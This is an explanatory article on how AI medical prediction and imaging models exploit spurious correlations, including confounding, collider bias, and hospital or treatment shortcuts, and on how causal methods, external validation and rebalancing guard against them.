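# When AI-found correlations in medicine mislead, and how causal methods guard against it

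## How does predicting an illness differ from knowing its cause?

Medical prediction models use a patient's records, such as scans, blood tests or prescriptions, to estimate the probability that the patient has an illness, or will develop or die of one. Doctors have used simple risk scores of this kind for decades. Machine-learning systems build them on a far larger scale by searching large datasets for any combination of features that correlates with the outcome. This search requires no theory of the disease, and a feature that improves the prediction stays in the model regardless of why it does so. For example, yellow-stained fingers predict lung cancer rather well because smoking causes both, but washing off the stains would not prevent the cancer.

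The link between stained fingers and cancer is a spurious correlation, meaning that the two are associated in the data but one does not cause the other in the way supposed. Such a correlation may do no harm when a model is used only to forecast. It becomes a problem when a doctor changes a treatment, or a company picks a drug target, based on it.

### Forecasting and intervening

A forecast estimates what will happen to patients with certain characteristics, but a treatment decision depends on what would happen if we treated them. Statisticians write the first as P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome Y among people who happen to have X. They write the second as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if somebody gave X to the whole population. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook on causal inference, that conditioning on X only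 narrows attention to some of the cases, while intervening on X changes the system.

A treatment that lowers the risk of an illness can still predict a higher risk of it. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a cardiovascular risk model based on the records of over 400,000 primary-care patients in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. If only the medication entry is changed, to show that she does not take it, the risk is 8%. Both figures may be accurate forecasts for women with those entries, but the difference is no reason to stop the medication. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led to both the prescription and the later disease.

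The woman needs to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between the outcome with a treatment and the outcome the same people would have had without it. Only one of these outcomes can be observed for any one person, since she either takes the tablets this year or does not. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, an introductory paper, treats this as the central problem of the field. Researchers therefore compare groups, and the reliability of the answer depends on how similar the groups are.

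### A drug that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same infection. Half are severely ill, and doctors give a new drug mainly to them.

| Patients | With the drug | Deaths | Without the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Severe and mild patients both do better with the drug than without it. Yet overall, 25% of the patients on the drug die, against 16% of the others, which makes the drug look harmful. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder here, which means it affects both the treatment and the outcome and so makes them correlate. When confounding arises because doctors choose treatments according to how ill the patient is, as in this hospital, it is called confounding by indication.

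A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows state which variables directly affect which. The hospital's has three arrows:

severity → drug

severity → death

drug → death

The drug and death correlate partly through the last arrow, which is the effect of interest, and partly by the roundabout route through severity. An intervention that gave everybody the drug would abolish the first arrow, because severity would no longer influence who gets it. The share of severe patients would stay the same, and so would the death rate for each combination of severity and treatment. From those two constants Pearl, Glymour and Jewell derive the adjustment formula, in which Z stands for the confounder and the sum runs over its values z:

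P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Half the patients are severely ill. If all the patients took the drug, the death rate would be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%, and if none did, it would be 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%. The drug prevents 7.5 deaths per 100 patients. The misleading totals come from giving the same four death rates the wrong weights, because 80% of the patients on the drug are severely ill, compared with 20% of those not on it.

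This works only if the hospital recorded severity. Without that record, no calculation on the remaining figures can recover the 17.5%. Data from a million patients would only give more precise estimates of the same 25% and 16%. The formula also requires that there are no other confounders and that some patients of each kind went without the drug. If the doctors had given it to every severe patient, the 40% would be unknown.

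Adjusting for every recorded variable can also mislead. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, and Z is blood pressure after treatment, adjusting for Z removes part of the effect being estimated. The usual rule, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell call the backdoor criterion, is to adjust for variables that block every path between treatment and outcome that starts with an arrow into the treatment, and for nothing that the treatment affects. In a model of Covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, current smokers had a lower death rate than non-smokers. Van Geloven and colleagues think the probable reason is that the model also adjusted for respiratory diseases, which smoking causes. The model's developers had warned against a causal reading, but French policy-makers nearly left smokers out of the shielding programme because of this result.

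### Reverse causation, colliders and chance

Confounding is one of four ways a factor can correlate with an illness without causing it. Another is reverse causation, in which the illness alters the factor, perhaps long before diagnosis.

early dementia → weight loss

*Body mass index and risk of dementia* (Kivimäki, Luukkonen and colleagues, 2018) pooled 39 cohort studies with 1.3 million people and reported the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the rate of an event in one group divided by the rate in another, counting at each moment only the people who have not yet had the event. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For every five extra units of body mass index, roughly the step from healthy weight to overweight, the hazard ratio for dementia was 0.71 in the first ten years after weighing, so extra weight seemed protective. More than twenty years after weighing, the ratio was 1.16.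 The researchers attribute this reversal to weight loss during the long early phase of dementia, which would make thinness shortly before diagnosis a symptom.

Other studies have found a similar pattern. *Cardiometabolic factors and risk of dementia in people with type 2 diabetes* (Lai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 249,958 English adults with type 2 diabetes, obesity was associated with a 32% lower risk of dementia within five years but a 43% higher risk at ten years or more. *Body mass index, diet, physical inactivity, and the incidence of dementia* (Floud, Simpson and colleagues, 2020), which followed over a million British women, found that inactive women had a 59% higher rate of dementia in the first five years but only a 5% higher rate after fifteen. This suggests that inactivity, too, is largely an early sign of dementia. However, long follow-up addresses only reverse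 causation. The 1.16 reported by Kivimäki and colleagues could still contain some confounding, although it barely changed when they adjusted for education, smoking and existing disease.

The 95% confidence interval for 0.71 is 0.66 to 0.77. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed such an interval each time, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, reports that even people with advanced statistical training commonly misread the 95% as the chance that a particular interval contains the true value. The 95% also holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The width of the interval reflects random variation, but bias can shift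 the whole interval, as it probably did here. The interval is narrow and well below 1, which is the wrong side of 1 for an estimate of what body weight does to the brain.

A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Selecting on it or adjusting for it creates a false association between those two.

ear infection → clinic visit ← throat infection

*Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* uses the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. If 100 of 1,000 people have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection, independently, then 10 have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic, which makes 190 patients. Of the 100 patients with an ear infection, 10% also have a throat infection, compared with all 90 of those without one, who would not otherwise be there. In the clinic's records, an ear infection therefore appears to protect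 strongly against a throat infection.

Data from the Covid-19 pandemic contained many misleading correlations. In *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) describe a British symptom-tracking app whose users were twice as likely to report Covid-19 symptoms if they took ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug. Among users who had taken a Covid-19 test, however, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Taking the drugs and feeling ill could both influence who used the app, and different factors determined who got tested.

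Finally, a correlation can arise by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, one in twenty tests of a non-existent association comes out positive. *Statistical challenges in the development and evaluation of marker-based clinical tests* puts the chance of at least one false finding at 19% when a marker is tested in four separate groups of patients. In *Identification of Drug–Cancer Associations*, Kristensen, Friis and colleagues (2022) screened 13,577 drug–cancer pairs in Danish registers. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about 680 positives at the 5% threshold.

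Stricter thresholds remove many of the associations that arise by chance, but not those that arise from bias. Kristensen and colleagues reviewed by hand the 274 associations that were strong and grew with the dose, and judged 199 of them likely to be the product of bias. Heavy users of varenicline, a drug for giving up smoking, had over four times the usual rate of one type of lung cancer, but the registers held no data on who smoked. People with only one or two prescriptions, far too small a dose to plausibly cause the cancer, had about three times the usual rate.

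Griffith and colleagues point out that confounding and reverse causation can improve a model's predictions, as long as new patients resemble those it was trained on. Recent weight loss, for example, helps to predict dementia. Removing every non-causal feature would often make a model less accurate, so developers who are aiming for accuracy have no incentive to do it.

### What randomisation does

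A randomised trial assigns the drug by coin toss or its electronic equivalent, so no arrow runs from severity to treatment. If the hospital above had tossed coins, each arm would have contained about 250 severe and 250 mild patients, and the death rates would have been near 17.5% and 25% without any adjustment or record of severity. Randomisation also tends to balance confounders that nobody has thought of, which is its main advantage over the adjustment formula. The arms may still differ by chance, but a confidence interval is meant to cover that kind of error.

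Trials have their own difficulties, because participants drop out or fail to take their tablets. Hazard ratios also need care because they compare survivors, and survival is a collider, meaning that both treatment and frailty affect it. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, construct a trial in which a drug halves everyone's death rate, whether or not they have an unknown genetic risk. The drug keeps more high-risk people alive, so its survivors become frailer than those in the other group, and for a time the hazard ratio drifts towards 1 even though the drug's effect hasn't changed. They still regard the ratio as a causal measure for a population, though not for an individual. Dumas and Stensrud (2025), in *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice*, prefer to report the chance of survival at a stated time. In one of their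 examples, a hazard ratio of 0.5 means 5.8 extra survivors per 100 after five years among patients without other illnesses, and 14.9 among patients with them.

Often there is no trial to rely on. Researchers can't assign people to smoke, or to be overweight for twenty years. Cancers caused by a drug tend to be rare and to appear long after a pre-approval trial has ended. Trials also tend to be small and to have strict entry criteria, and they estimate an average effect, which may not apply to an individual patient.

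### Why a high AUC is no evidence about treatment

Developers commonly report a model's accuracy as its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen ill person above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Treatment does not enter into the definition. Take the invented hospital once more, with a model that ranks patients by severity alone, and let the AUC measure how well it ranks those who die above those who survive (ties count half). The doctors could use the score in several ways:

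| Who gets the drug | Deaths per 1,000 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 175 | 0.72 |
| Severe patients only | 200 | 0.66 |
| As in the original records | 205 | 0.68 |
| Mild patients only | 225 | 0.75 |
| No one | 250 | 0.70 |

The AUC is highest when doctors reserve the drug for mild cases, even though 20 more patients die than under the old practice. Severe patients die more often without the drug, as predicted, so the score ranks patients by risk more accurately.

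van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this is no freak of the numbers. Their own example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. To spare people pointless side-effects, a centre reserves it for those with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have gained lose it, die sooner, and confirm the prediction. Their proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. Within it the converse also holds: when a model steers an effective treatment to high-risk patients who previously got none, its AUC can fall because it is doing good. Calibration, the agreement between forecast and observed risks, is no way out either. In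 the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start to use it has changed nothing.

*From algorithms to action* (2022) notes that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's criteria for endorsing risk models do not rule out models that are accurate in validation but harmful in use. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) adds that clinicians may modify what a model recommends, so the same model with the same threshold can lead to different outcomes in different clinics.

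### Where causes matter most

Drug repurposing means finding a new use for an existing drug, which can save much of the time and cost of developing one from scratch. Researchers now run large-scale searches of health records for candidates. *Systematically exploring repurposing effects of antihypertensives*, for example, covers blood-pressure drugs and 262 outcomes. A spurious correlation in such a search can lead researchers to test a useless drug in trials.

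Stratified medicine means grouping patients by how doctors expect them to respond to treatment, then choosing a treatment for each group. Doctors therefore need to know the effect of a treatment in each group. An ordinary prediction model estimates only the group's risk, and a high-risk group may gain little from the treatment.

When researchers can't run a randomised trial, or haven't yet run one, they have three main safeguards. Target-trial emulation designs an analysis of existing records to copy, step by step, the randomised trial they would have liked to run. Mendelian randomisation uses inherited genetic variants that alter an exposure to test whether the exposure causes a disease. Causal discovery uses algorithms to infer all or part of a causal graph from data.

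## What do medical image models learn instead of disease?

In December 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth published a deliberately absurd experiment in *Scientific Reports*. They trained neural networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, though a knee holds no trace of either habit. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, where guessing would score 0.5. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the researchers say that the scores were not due to chance and that they do not reveal anything new about knees.

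The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study with several clinical centres. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, had already found that a network could tell from an image in this collection which centre had taken it, with over 95% accuracy. The centres' patients also differed in their demographics and outcomes. If their diets differed too, the causal graph looks like this:

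X-ray appearance ← clinical centre → beer drinking

A network that can identify the centre, or the make of its X-ray machine, can therefore predict beer drinking better than chance. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a model relies on for its predictions. Hill and colleagues tried to block the shortcuts they knew of, such as the centre and the machine's manufacturer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* says these attempts were only marginally successful, because the networks then learned some other pattern. Networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

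### Hospitals, markers and chest drains

In the best-known early case, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. Based on radiology reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, but only about 1% of the others were. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 of the Indiana images had a pneumonia label.

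The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score can exceed both because the AUC measures how often a model ranks an ill patient above a healthy one, and most such pairs in the combined test include one patient from each hospital. If pneumonia was as common in the test images as in the whole collection, about 73% of the pairs matched an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH. A model that identified only the hospital would rank all of these correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai patient higher. It would also get half of the same-hospital pairs right by chance, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a model, which used nothing in the X-ray, and it scored 0.861.

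A network trained to identify the hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

Covid-19 X-ray datasets had a more extreme version of this problem. Many developers took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources tracked the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, mostly figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. The network trained on it did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from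 the Valencia region of Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from its own dataset and worse on the other one, even though the Spanish images all came from one region. Simpler networks did no better, and the gap did not close when images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19 in them.

A third shortcut comes from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, which is clearly visible on later X-rays.

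collapsed lung → chest drain

Many of the NIH images with a collapsed lung also contain a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the drain, which is much easier to see than a thin rim of air. In an emergency department, such a network might miss untreated patients, who have no drain yet and most need a diagnosis. The NIH labels do not record drains, so to study this shortcut, *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) first had to train a separate drain detector, which found every drain in its test set and was 97.1% accurate overall. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites another dataset, in which the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly.

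### Why training favours the easy cue

Training adjusts a network's parameters, about seven million of them in the pneumonia study, to reduce its average error on the training images. The error is the same whether a correct answer is based on the lung or on a metal token. But a token looks similar in every image from one hospital, whereas pneumonia varies between patients and may be faint, so the network reduces its error sooner by using the token. Once it classifies nearly all the training images correctly, little error remains, and the network learns little about the subtler signs of disease from further training. Developers often worsen the problem by shrinking X-rays to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes fine detail but leaves the coarse differences between hospitals.

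How easily a network can read a cue seems to matter as much as how well the cue correlates with the disease. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) arranged breast MRI scans from a single hospital so that every training slice with a tumour came from a scanner of one magnetic field strength, and every tumour-free slice from a scanner of another. People cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye. Two types of network trained on these slices reached 99% accuracy on validation images arranged the same way, but 52% and 55% on test images without that link between tumour and field strength. Networks trained without the link scored about 80% on the same test. When the researchers instead tied the tumour label just as tightly to patients' ethnicity, test accuracy fell only to about 72%. Ethnicity is presumably harder to read from a breast MRI slice than field strength is.

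The 99% also explains why developers miss the problem. They usually split one dataset at random into training and test images, so both parts contain the same spurious correlation and the shortcut earns full marks on the test. Zech and colleagues demonstrated this by choosing how common pneumonia was at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
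|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the shortcut became more useful, the score that a developer would normally publish rose and the score at a new hospital fell.

### Present, encoded or used

After finding a cue in a dataset, researchers need two further steps to show that a model depends on it, and each step needs its own evidence. Researchers often draw that conclusion from finding the cue alone.

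A model can use an image property as a shortcut if the property differs between ill and healthy patients. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate Covid-positive from Covid-negative X-rays, its property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast both separated the groups in COVIDx, an open dataset from the computer-science community, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

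A model encodes a cue if someone can recover it from the model's internal features, the numbers the model computes from an image before making a prediction. Researchers check this by training a small second classifier to predict the cue from those features. Even if the classifier succeeds, the model may not use the cue in its final prediction. Hill and colleagues make a similar point about the year an X-ray was taken. Health Imaging quotes them as saying that a model's ability to learn a variable "merely establishes potential" when its task is something else.

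To find out whether a prediction depends on a cue, researchers have to change the cue, leave the clinical content alone, and run the model again. If f(image) is the predicted probability of disease, the model's reliance on the cue is

average of [ f(image with the cue changed) − f(original image) ]

This is an intervention in the sense used in the previous section, with the model in place of the patient. Unlike a patient, a model can process both versions, so researchers observe both outcomes.

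DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left–right markers between a Covid-positive and a Covid-negative X-ray. The predicted odds of Covid-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. Because pasting over any part of an image might change the prediction, they also swapped random patches of the same size, which had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image, as in X-rays from the source of the positive cases, also raised the odds.

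Heatmaps are a cruder test. They colour the parts of an image that most affect the model's output, and they first made DeGrave and colleagues suspicious of the markers. But they don't show why those parts matter, so people have to guess. The knee networks also came with heatmaps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious.

Masking removes a whole region of the image. In *Mask of truth* by Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), a network that detected fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) had an AUC of 0.86 on X-rays with the lungs blacked out, and 0.47 on X-rays with everything except the lungs blacked out. These two scores are weak evidence that the network ignored the disease, because the score recovered to 0.91 when the visible area was a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. Some of the useful signal evidently lay just outside the outline,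 where the fluid itself may be. Networks trained with the entire rectangle removed provide better evidence that models learn something other than the disease. They still scored at least 0.85 for effusion on images from the same source, but 0.58 on another dataset. The same tests on eye photographs were more reassuring for glaucoma, since scores were near chance once the optic disc was removed.

### Vision-language models

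The early cases involved networks built for one task. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. Their training data are far larger and more varied, but the question gives them another source of shortcuts.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested openly available systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model that received no images got 55.3% right, outscoring two of the five models that did receive them. One of those two answered yes to everything. On a subset in which every finding was present, the text-only model scored 91.8% because it usually answers yes.

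The researchers then kept each question but replaced the X-ray with one from another patient that had the opposite label. Three vision-language models and an image-only classifier did use the image, but they still gave roughly half of their previously correct answers after the swap had made those answers wrong. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

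Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the lesion, whereas a swap changes the whole patient. They erased the lesion with software that fills the gap with plausible tissue and, for comparison, made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image. Nine commercial models were right on 83% to 89% of the images with a lesion. After the erasure, they still reported the finding in 41% to 62% of cases.

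None of the nine models reported anything on a blank image, so the wording of the question alone cannot explain why they reported lesions that had been erased. The models may have relied on surroundings that usually accompany a lesion, or on remnants that the software left behind. To check for remnants, specialists examined 36 of the erasures and accepted 20. The models still reported the finding 43% of the time on those 20, which suggests that they relied on the surroundings, though 20 images is a small sample.

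The matched edit elsewhere in the image is essential to the design. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (2026) inserted artificial findings into CT scans, along with sham edits that lacked the finding. The sham for a collapsed lung, which added noise but no air, raised the scores of the model MedGemma 1.5. Without this comparison, the model would have appeared to detect the collapse. Several other models' scores varied from scan to scan but barely changed when 400 ml of fluid was inserted, so a model can depend on the image without depending on the disease in it.

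A model's written explanation is poor evidence of what it based its answer on. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two models missed all 432 collapsed lungs. For one X-ray, both wrote in fluent anatomical language that the lungs were fully expanded, while two other models correctly reported the collapse.

### Testing at other hospitals

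The most obvious remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. It exposed the shortcuts in the pneumonia and Covid-19 networks, and it doesn't require a theory about which shortcut a model might be using, but it is still uncommon. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to particular tasks. Only 173 of the studies (24.5%) had confirmed independent external validation. Several of these models are for pathology slides, whose stains and scanners vary between laboratories much as X-ray equipment does between hospitals. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that a shortcut in a foundation model can also pass to every task that developers build on it.

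A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital even if it didn't use a shortcut, because the patients may be less ill or the labels may follow different rules. Mount Sinai's images, for instance, were labeled as pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

A network that stays accurate at a new hospital may still be relying on shortcuts, because some shortcuts are available everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, about as well in outside data as in data from the sources they were trained on. If men are more likely than women to have the disease at both the original hospital and the new one, a network that relies on sex will pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of Covid-19, and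 that even the performance that held up at new hospitals was suspect.

### Rebalancing and separating features

Two other remedies alter the training. Rebalancing repeats the rare kinds of image, such as healthy patients from the hospital with more disease, until the cue no longer predicts the label. Feature disentanglement splits the network's internal features into one set for the disease and another for the nuisance factor, and penalises any statistical dependence between them. The network then minimises

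prediction error + λ × dependence between the two sets of features

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, adversarial training, keeps a single set of features and penalises the network whenever a second classifier can recover the nuisance factor from it.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared these methods on three datasets. In the first, of handwritten digits, the network had to separate low from high digits, and the thickness of the pen stroke was the nuisance factor. The second consisted of chest X-rays from a public collection called CheXpert, with pleural effusion as the disease and sex as the nuisance factor. The third contained retinal scans, some with drusen (deposits under the retina), to which the researchers added an artificial image filter. They selected the training images so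 that disease and nuisance factor agreed in 95% of them. Then they reversed the correlation in the test images, which penalises any use of the shortcut:

| Method | AUC, digits | AUC, effusion | AUC, drusen | Training time, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 19 min |
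| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52 min |

Without a remedy, the effusion network performed slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance and had almost no downside. Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence. Adding distance correlation made a clear difference only for the retinal scans, where the results of rebalancing alone varied considerably between training runs.

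The benchmark also illustrates the difference between encoding a cue and using it. After rebalancing, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from the effusion features with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% without a remedy and 50% by guessing. Yet the AUC for effusion was 0.84, close to the best in the table. Adding distance correlation lowered the classifier's accuracy to 54% but raised the AUC by only 0.01.

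These results probably make the methods look better than they are. Each experiment had one nuisance factor, which the researchers knew and had labelled, and the correlation was very strong. With the digits, no method helped much until the agreement exceeded 85%. All the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the benchmark doesn't show what would happen at a new hospital. Müller and Berens warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when it loses the first, as the knee networks did.

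In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell older from younger people by their brain scans, using data in which age group was correlated with two nuisance factors, sex and the study that supplied the scan. Accuracy fell from 96% to 27% when the correlations were reversed. With a method that removed only one factor at a time, accuracy still fell to 46%. Removing both together gave 83%. Rebalancing the data gave 82% but more than tripled the number of training images. Both approaches require someone to identify the nuisance factors in advance.

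Training on edited images is a newer approach. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with erased lesions and on matched edits, after which it reported only 9.6% of erased lesions as present. On datasets new to the model, the rate was 8.3%, compared with 32% to 42% for three leading commercial models. But it also detected only 48% of the real lesions in those datasets, while Gemini 4 Argon detected 74%. On pairs of unedited colonoscopy images from the same patient, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than the model before this training. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital but reported 22% of erased lesions as present.

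### What forced invariance deletes

Disentanglement and adversarial training both push a model towards invariance, meaning that its disease features should carry no information about the nuisance factor. In strongly correlated data, this requirement conflicts with detecting the disease. Suppose a training set has 500 men, of whom 475 have an effusion, and 500 women, of whom 25 do. A perfect detector would flag 95% of the men and 5% of the women, so its output would be strongly related to sex. An invariant model must flag the same share of men as of women. If it flags half of each group and makes as few errors as possible, it will be right about 275 men and 275 women, or 55% of the total, and flagging a different share would not improve that figure.

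In practice λ sets the balance between invariance and accuracy, so the limit is not absolute, and the mutual-information method did well without rebalancing. But the conflict helps explain why distance correlation alone barely improved the effusion results. Rebalancing removes this conflict because half the men and half the women in the training data then have an effusion, so a perfect detector is automatically invariant to sex.

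Rebalancing can't help when the data has no examples of some combination of source and diagnosis. In the Covid-19 data, no positive image came from the NIH, so there were none to repeat. When source and diagnosis are perfectly correlated, a detector that is fully invariant to the source can do no better than guess, so DeGrave and colleagues rule out methods that enforce this invariance in such datasets.

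Even with plenty of data, a factor treated as a nuisance may matter clinically. Fay and colleagues treat age as a nuisance factor in some of their experiments, but heart failure and cancer, both common causes of pleural effusion, become more frequent with age. A model that discards everything related to age therefore also discards evidence about how likely the disease is. The type of X-ray machine can also indicate how sick a patient is. At Mount Sinai, most portable images came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Whether to remove a factor depends on why it correlates with the disease and what the model is for, neither of which can be determined from the images alone.

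### Why accuracy at every hospital is not enough

Doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains and use portable X-ray machines for very ill patients. Zech and colleagues note that a model which exploits these practices may generalise well and still have little clinical use. For example, a model that detects drains could pass an external test in every country but never find a collapsed lung before a doctor did, because doctors insert the drain after they diagnose the collapse.

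A model that detected collapsed lungs from the air around them, without shortcuts, at any hospital would be a good diagnostic tool, but it would not show which patients need a drain. Some small collapses heal without one, and a drain can cause pain, bleeding and infection. The training labels record whether a lung had collapsed but not the effect of draining it, so a model can't learn that effect from them, however well it reads the images.

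## Why do patient records mislead models about risk?

A patient's record reflects what the staff did as well as how ill the patient was. It contains a potassium level because somebody ordered the test, and a diagnosis because a doctor looked for the disease. Whether the patient survived also depended partly on the treatment.

illness → clinicians' decisions → record

illness → record

Training does not separate these two routes. This hardly affects forecasts within the same hospital, since the decisions carry real information about the illness, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses the forecasts to change the decisions.

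### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers still judged the neural networks too risky to use on patients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), this was because another of the project's systems, which expressed what it learned as readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying.

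Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than the others, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well.

asthma → intensive care → survival

The forecast was therefore right for patients with asthma who received intensive care, but a hospital that sent them home because of it would have taken that care away. According to Caruana's account in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors offered this explanation and thought it probable.

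The neural networks had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected them for asthma, but it had no way to look for similar errors, such as predicting a low risk for pregnant women because they had also received aggressive treatment. It chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a weight that the team could see and change.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died, to train a newer kind of readable model that draws a separate risk curve for each feature. The model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability no longer meant lower accuracy. It again rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that patients with these conditions also got earlier or more aggressive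 care. Developers can delete such a curve or redraw it by hand. But the data contain little about how patients with asthma fare at home, so the new curve has to come from expert judgement. Somebody also has to notice the error, which was easy for asthma because the result contradicted what doctors already knew.

### Test orders as a sign of illness

The same model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. Doctors had probably not ordered the test for patients who looked well.

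In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with the patient's chance of survival, regardless of its result. The researchers could compare the timing of the order with the result for 174 tests, and in 118 of them (68%) the timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did.

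Hospital routine explains much of why patient records mislead models about risk. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, staff usually collect blood in the early morning so the results are ready for the ward round three or four hours later. A sample taken at another hour often means someone was worried about the patient. The review also describes researchers who mistook the effects of sampling habits for those of the body clock. Glucose levels in critically ill patients varied over 24 hours partly because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

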